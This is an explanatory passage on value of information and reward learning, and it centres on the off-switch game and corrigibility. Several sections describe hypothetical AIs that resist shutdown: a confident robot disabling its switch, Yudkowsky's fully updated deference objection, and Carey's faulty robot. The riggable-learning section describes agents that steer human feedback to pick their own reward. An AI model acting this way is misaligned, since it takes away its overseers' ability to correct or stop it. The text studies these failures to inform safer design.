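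This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' guarantee, which also weakens exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks. So developers have the most reason to explore deliberately when they intend to optimise hard and suspect that the model rarely gives the best responses.

Optimism also has drawbacks. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses that nobody has judged, and most of the unusual ones are bad. If the reward model can't generalise from one bad response to others like it, the judges may have to reject them one at a time. A system that looks for unpredictable judgments can also run into a version of the noisy TV problem. If two wordings are equally good, judges will split evenly between them however often they are asked, so further comparisons won't improve the system's answers.

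A language model can often explore more safely than the caterpillar can. Developers can show a strange response to judges without giving it to users, so a bad guess wastes only a judgment. They can therefore be optimistic when choosing which responses to have judged and pessimistic when choosing which to release. A robot that can learn whether a ramp is safe only by driving down it can't separate testing from acting in this way.

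## What further information about the reward is worth

Asking people what they prefer takes their time, so a system that can ask has to decide when an answer is worth having. The usual measure is the value of information, which is the increase in expected reward from choosing after getting the answer instead of before. Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966 helped make this calculation a standard part of decision analysis.

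### Pricing an answer

Suppose a system can take a safe option worth 5 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 12 or −6. The risky option is worth 3 on average, so the system takes the safe one. If it could first learn what the risky option is worth, it would take that option when it is worth 12 and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 8.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 3.5. If U is an option's reward,

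value of perfect information = average of (highest U) − highest (average U).

van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), in *Value of Information*, compare perfect information to consulting a clairvoyant. Before asking, the system has to expect each answer with the probability it already gives to the corresponding event.

The value of an answer that may be wrong is the average, over the possible answers, of the best expected reward after each one, minus the best expected reward now. Suppose an answer is right 80% of the time. After "good", the risky option is worth 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, so the system takes it. After "bad", the system takes the safe option, which is worth 5. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 6.7 and the answer is worth 6.7 − 5 = 1.7.

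| Accuracy of the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 3.5 |

A single answer with 60% accuracy is worthless because the system would take the safe option whatever the answer was. But two independent answers with this accuracy are worth 0.38 together, because the system would take the risky option if both were favourable. A system that evaluates only one question at a time would therefore never ask the first.

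An agent that treats its estimate of 3 as exact assigns zero value to every answer, even a perfect one, because it expects to choose the safe option whatever the answer is. The mean reward is enough to choose between the two options now, but not to decide whether to ask.

### Why free evidence helps an ideal reasoner

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the reward an ideal reasoner expects. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

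Let a be the best option now. The expected reward of a after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, equals its expected reward now. The reasoner could ignore the answer and still choose a, so choosing the best option after each answer must do at least as well. It does strictly better if some answer would make another option better than a.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) stresses that this assumes the reasoner maximises expected reward, updates by Bayes' rule and is certain that it will do both. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible machine would allow for faults in its own reasoning. Neth argues that if a reasoner has any doubt that it will update correctly, it is rational in some situations for it to refuse free information.

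Planners that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also refuse it. Suppose a planner values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. In the example, after a favourable answer with 80% accuracy, the planner values the risky option at −6 + 0.8² × 18 = 5.5 and takes it. But before asking, it sees a 10% chance that the answer will mislead it into a loss of 6. It values the plan of asking and then choosing at

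−6 + 0.9² × 11 + 0.4² × 7 = 4.0,

which is less than the 5 it can have without asking. An expected-reward maximiser would pay up to 1.7 for the same answer. Designers who make a planner more cautious may therefore also weaken its reason to consult people.

### Choices that can't be undone

A planner that acts on its mean estimate can commit too early even when evidence will arrive whatever it does, as when a survey is already under way. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

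Suppose the road is equally likely to be worth 12 or −6, and keeping the forest is worth 0. A survey will show which value is correct in a year, and delaying the project until then costs 1. A planner that uses only the mean compares 3 for building now with 2 for building next year, so it builds now. A planner that expects to learn from the survey will build next year only if the road is worth 12, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 12 − 1 = 5.

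Waiting is better as long as it reduces the reward by less than 3, the value of the survey's information. Economists call this value the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in 1974. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that their argument concerns information that arrives whether or not development goes ahead.

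Waiting is better here only because building the road is irreversible. If the planner could remove the road and restore the forest for less than 2, building at once would be better. Once the forest is gone, the information is worth nothing. In the earlier cart example, the information was worth the same whatever the first push was, so expecting to learn the target later didn't change the best first push.

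*Option Value and Flexibility* describes the classical result that the prospect of learning always favours more flexible decisions. The result is reliable for all-or-nothing choices like the road, but it can fail when planners choose how much to build and the benefits aren't proportional to the amount.

A household robot also has to act while it is still uncertain about what its owner wants, without ruining things it may later learn the owner cares about. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that nobody would want a robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake.

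To measure that damage, they calculate how much an action lowers the total reward the robot could still achieve under each plausible reward function, compared with doing nothing. They count gains as zero and average over the reward functions. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want blue or green walls. Painting them blue does no damage if the owner wants blue, but lowers the achievable reward from 10 to 4 if the owner wants green, so the average damage is half of 6, or 3.

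The robot subtracts a multiple of this number when it chooses each action. Subtracting it from the reward would discourage the robot from starting to redecorate. Because the penalty applies to single actions, the robot can move the furniture and buy brushes, then stop to ask before it paints.

### The off switch as a source of information

A person's decision to stop a machine is also evidence about the reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with a plan whose value to a person is U. Only the person knows U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person lets it continue when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

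Waiting therefore earns U or 0, whichever is higher. The robot's incentive to wait is

average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0),

which is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks that the plan could be either good or bad. If U is equally likely to be 12 or −6, acting is worth 3, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 6. The incentive of 3 is the value of perfect information about the plan.

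A robot that treats U = 3 as exact has no such incentive. If the person never makes mistakes, the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting. If the person has a 1% chance of pressing the switch by mistake, the robot values waiting at 2.97, so it prefers to disable the switch. It treats being switched off as a random interruption from which it learns nothing.

An uncertain robot can tolerate a lot of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, with

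P(person allows the plan) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With U at 12 or −6, the robot prefers to wait until β reaches about 14.3. At that point the person rejects the good plan 30% of the time and allows the bad one 40% of the time.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that when the robot's belief about U, the utility of its proposed action, is normally distributed, its incentive to let a person switch it off equals the variance of U times how strongly the person's choices respond to U, minus the size of the mean times the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The incentive can be negative if the robot is confident and the person is unreliable. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

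Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations where the robot had a noisy reading of the person's preferences, it performed best on average when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though this uncertainty may not be enough.

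### How confidence erodes deference

Neth examines what happens when the person's answer is sometimes misleading, for example because the robot mishears. In Neth's version of an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about the booking's value is uniform over some range. If each answer has the same chance of being wrong, Rob should book without asking once that chance exceeds

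L / (G + L),

where G is the average of max(U, 0) and L is the average of max(−U, 0). The formula applies when the average of U is positive. The first two rows below use Neth's ranges, and the third is a more extreme case.

| Rob's range for U | Value of booking at once | Value of deferring to a reliable answer | Error rate above which Rob won't defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
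| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Under Good's theorem, Rob has no reason to avoid hearing the answer, but the theorem doesn't imply that he will obey it. With the range from −10 to 90 and a 2% error rate, for example, Rob would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 after hearing "no".

One reply is that Rob is right to overrule Alice if "no" is more likely to be an error than a real objection. Neth accepts this when Rob's prior is reasonable. But designers wanted deference as a safeguard because they couldn't specify Alice's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over her preferences may be just as hard.

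Other changes to the game also weaken deference. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the robot can act over 100 rounds. If the person switches it off in the first round, a robot that maximises reward will conclude that its first plan was bad, but it will stay on because it may have a better plan to propose. Adding a "wait" button fixes this case by letting the person reject one plan without ending the game. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that none of its plans is worth carrying out. If each question also reduces the reward, the best robot won't ask every time it picks up a mug, and will sometimes take actions that the person would have stopped.

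*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot and the person different information. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy can require the robot to avoid being switched off, for example when it knows that a suspicious-looking plan is safe. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected reward, but limited communication can make the robot defer to the person less.

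### Learning first and obeying later

A robot in the off-switch game can learn about U only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases an objection known as "fully updated deference" on this possibility. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

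In one of its examples, an AI thinks that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the AI guesses, it expects 0.5. If it lets people switch it off and pursue their own goals, it might expect 0.8. But if it stays on, finds out which product they want and makes that one, it expects 1. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, and if people want neither product, nothing it learns will correct its belief that they want one of the two.

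Russell replied that this AI goes wrong because its prior assigns zero probability to the truth. An AI with a broad prior would converge on what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission until then. If its final reward function was slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be much better off than without the AI.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop investigating when further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It would then maximise its mean reward, which might be far from human values. It could also foresee this and resist being switched off beforehand. A rule good enough to prevent this would produce an AI that people never needed to stop, but it wouldn't make a flawed AI willing to stop.

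Both positions follow from the value-of-information formula. The AI has an incentive to defer only while it expects to learn something from the person's decision that it can't learn more easily another way. Russell's argument is about whether the AI will have learned the right reward by the time that incentive disappears, while Yudkowsky's is about what happens if it hasn't.

### When the prior is wrong

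*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes deference fail. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to people, with equal probability, and an alternative is always worth 1. In 10% of robots, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. A faulty robot can learn perfectly from its instructions which case holds, but it prefers the risky action in both, so no instruction changes its choice. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all games. That averages to a loss of 2.5 per game, which exceeds the 2 that people can gain at most.

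An off switch that the robot can ignore changes nothing, because the faulty robot always expects to do better by continuing. If programmers instead force the robot to shut down on command, people can order the alternative action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average reward of 0.9. But this protection fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works.

Carey also tests a scheme that gives the robot, on shutdown, the reward it expected from continuing. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the switch if doing so would slightly increase its reward. Carey recommends designs whose safety depends on one small, verified component instead of on an entire prior and reward function.

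Nayebi takes a similar approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The agent has separate objectives for deference, keeping its off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and task reward, ranked so that no amount of task reward can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves guarantees for this design in multi-step games with incomplete information. The agent need not be uncertain about its task to defer, but its designers must define deference correctly.

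### Steering the feedback

So far, the person's answer has been evidence about a reward that already exists. If the feedback itself defines the reward, an agent can gain by influencing what people say. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to a child choosing between two careers, who adopts the one recommended by the first parent it asks. Being a banker earns 10 under the banker reward, and being a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose the banker reward by asking the mother first.

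Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. In an unriggable process, that average is the same for every policy. Good's proof uses a similar fact, that an option's average expected reward after an answer equals its expected reward today. An agent with a riggable learning process can change this average, so an answer can be valuable to the agent even if the agent learns nothing new from it.

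The simulation uses a small grid with the money and a stethoscope in different squares. Each move has a penalty of 0.1, and an agent that asks nobody still considers the two rewards equally likely. The simulation treats the mother's answer as correct and compares the ordinary agent with one that follows what the mother would have said if asked.

| What the parents say | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | True reward | True reward of the second agent |
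|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but they agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because the banker reward takes effect only once it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question because it would dislike the answer. A riggable agent may even accept a loss under every possible reward. If asking the mother carried an extra penalty of 1 under both rewards, the child would still ask her and earn 9 instead of 1.

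The third row shows why unriggability isn't enough. Both parents are equally likely to say "banker", so the average learned reward is the same whichever parent the agent asks, but the agent still asks the wrong one. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. If the agent can reverse the reward before the toss, it will, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The reward still favours each side half the time, so the process counts as unriggable.

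The stronger condition is that facts outside the agent's control must determine the reward, so the agent can discover it but not change it. Armstrong and colleagues call a reward-learning process that meets this condition uninfluenceable. An instruction to maximise whatever someone will write in an envelope an hour from now fails the condition, because the agent could write the message itself. The condition is met if the agent is instead told to maximise what someone would have written if it had never been switched on.

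Any learning process can in theory be made uninfluenceable in this way, but the designers have to define what would have happened and what counts as writing or asking. They also lose flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Choosing what to ask

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe two common aims for a system that chooses its own questions. It can ask whatever would teach it the most about the reward, or whatever would most reduce expected regret. These aims can conflict. Suppose a robot is baking a cake and doesn't know which of eight wall colours its owner likes or whether the owner eats nuts. Asking about the walls would remove more uncertainty, but only the answer about nuts could change how the robot makes the cake.

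In one of their examples, an assistant books a flight for Alice. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. Suppose an hour of Alice's time is equally likely to be worth 20 cents, $1, $2 or $5 to her. Each of these values makes a different flight best. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should book the $6 flight, which costs $10.10 on average including the value of her time.

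| Question to Alice | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| Would you pay $1 more to save 4 hours? | $0.90 |
| Would you pay $4 more to save 3 hours? | $1.35 |
| Would you pay $3 more to save 1 hour? | $1.10 |
| All three | $1.65 |

The middle question alone provides more than four-fifths of the available value. After that, the assistant can expect to gain only another 30 cents from further questions. If each question takes 50 cents' worth of Alice's attention, the assistant should ask the middle one and then book.

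The savings can be much larger when there are more options. Suppose 1,024 flights are ordered by price, and each is best for some value of Alice's time. The assistant can find the best one by asking ten questions that each halve the remaining flights. If it compared neighbouring flights in random order, it would need about 680 answers on average. If a fifth of the answers were wrong at random, it could ask each of the ten questions 15 times and follow the majority, which would take 150 answers and fail about 4% of the time. These savings depend on having only one unknown number, the value of Alice's time. A reward model for language has far more unknowns, and finding a question that halves the possibilities is much harder.

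To ask good questions, the assistant also needs a posterior that reflects how uncertain it should be. Alice may say that she wants the shortest flight although she has usually booked cheap ones. If the assistant's models of both behaviours are right, Bayes' rule requires multiplying the two pieces of evidence together, but if one model is wrong, this can produce a confident but meaningless result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead spread probability over the rewards suggested by each source and the compromises between them, which gives the assistant a reason to ask Alice before it books. The more possibilities it keeps open, the more likely it is to include the right one, but the less it can do without asking.
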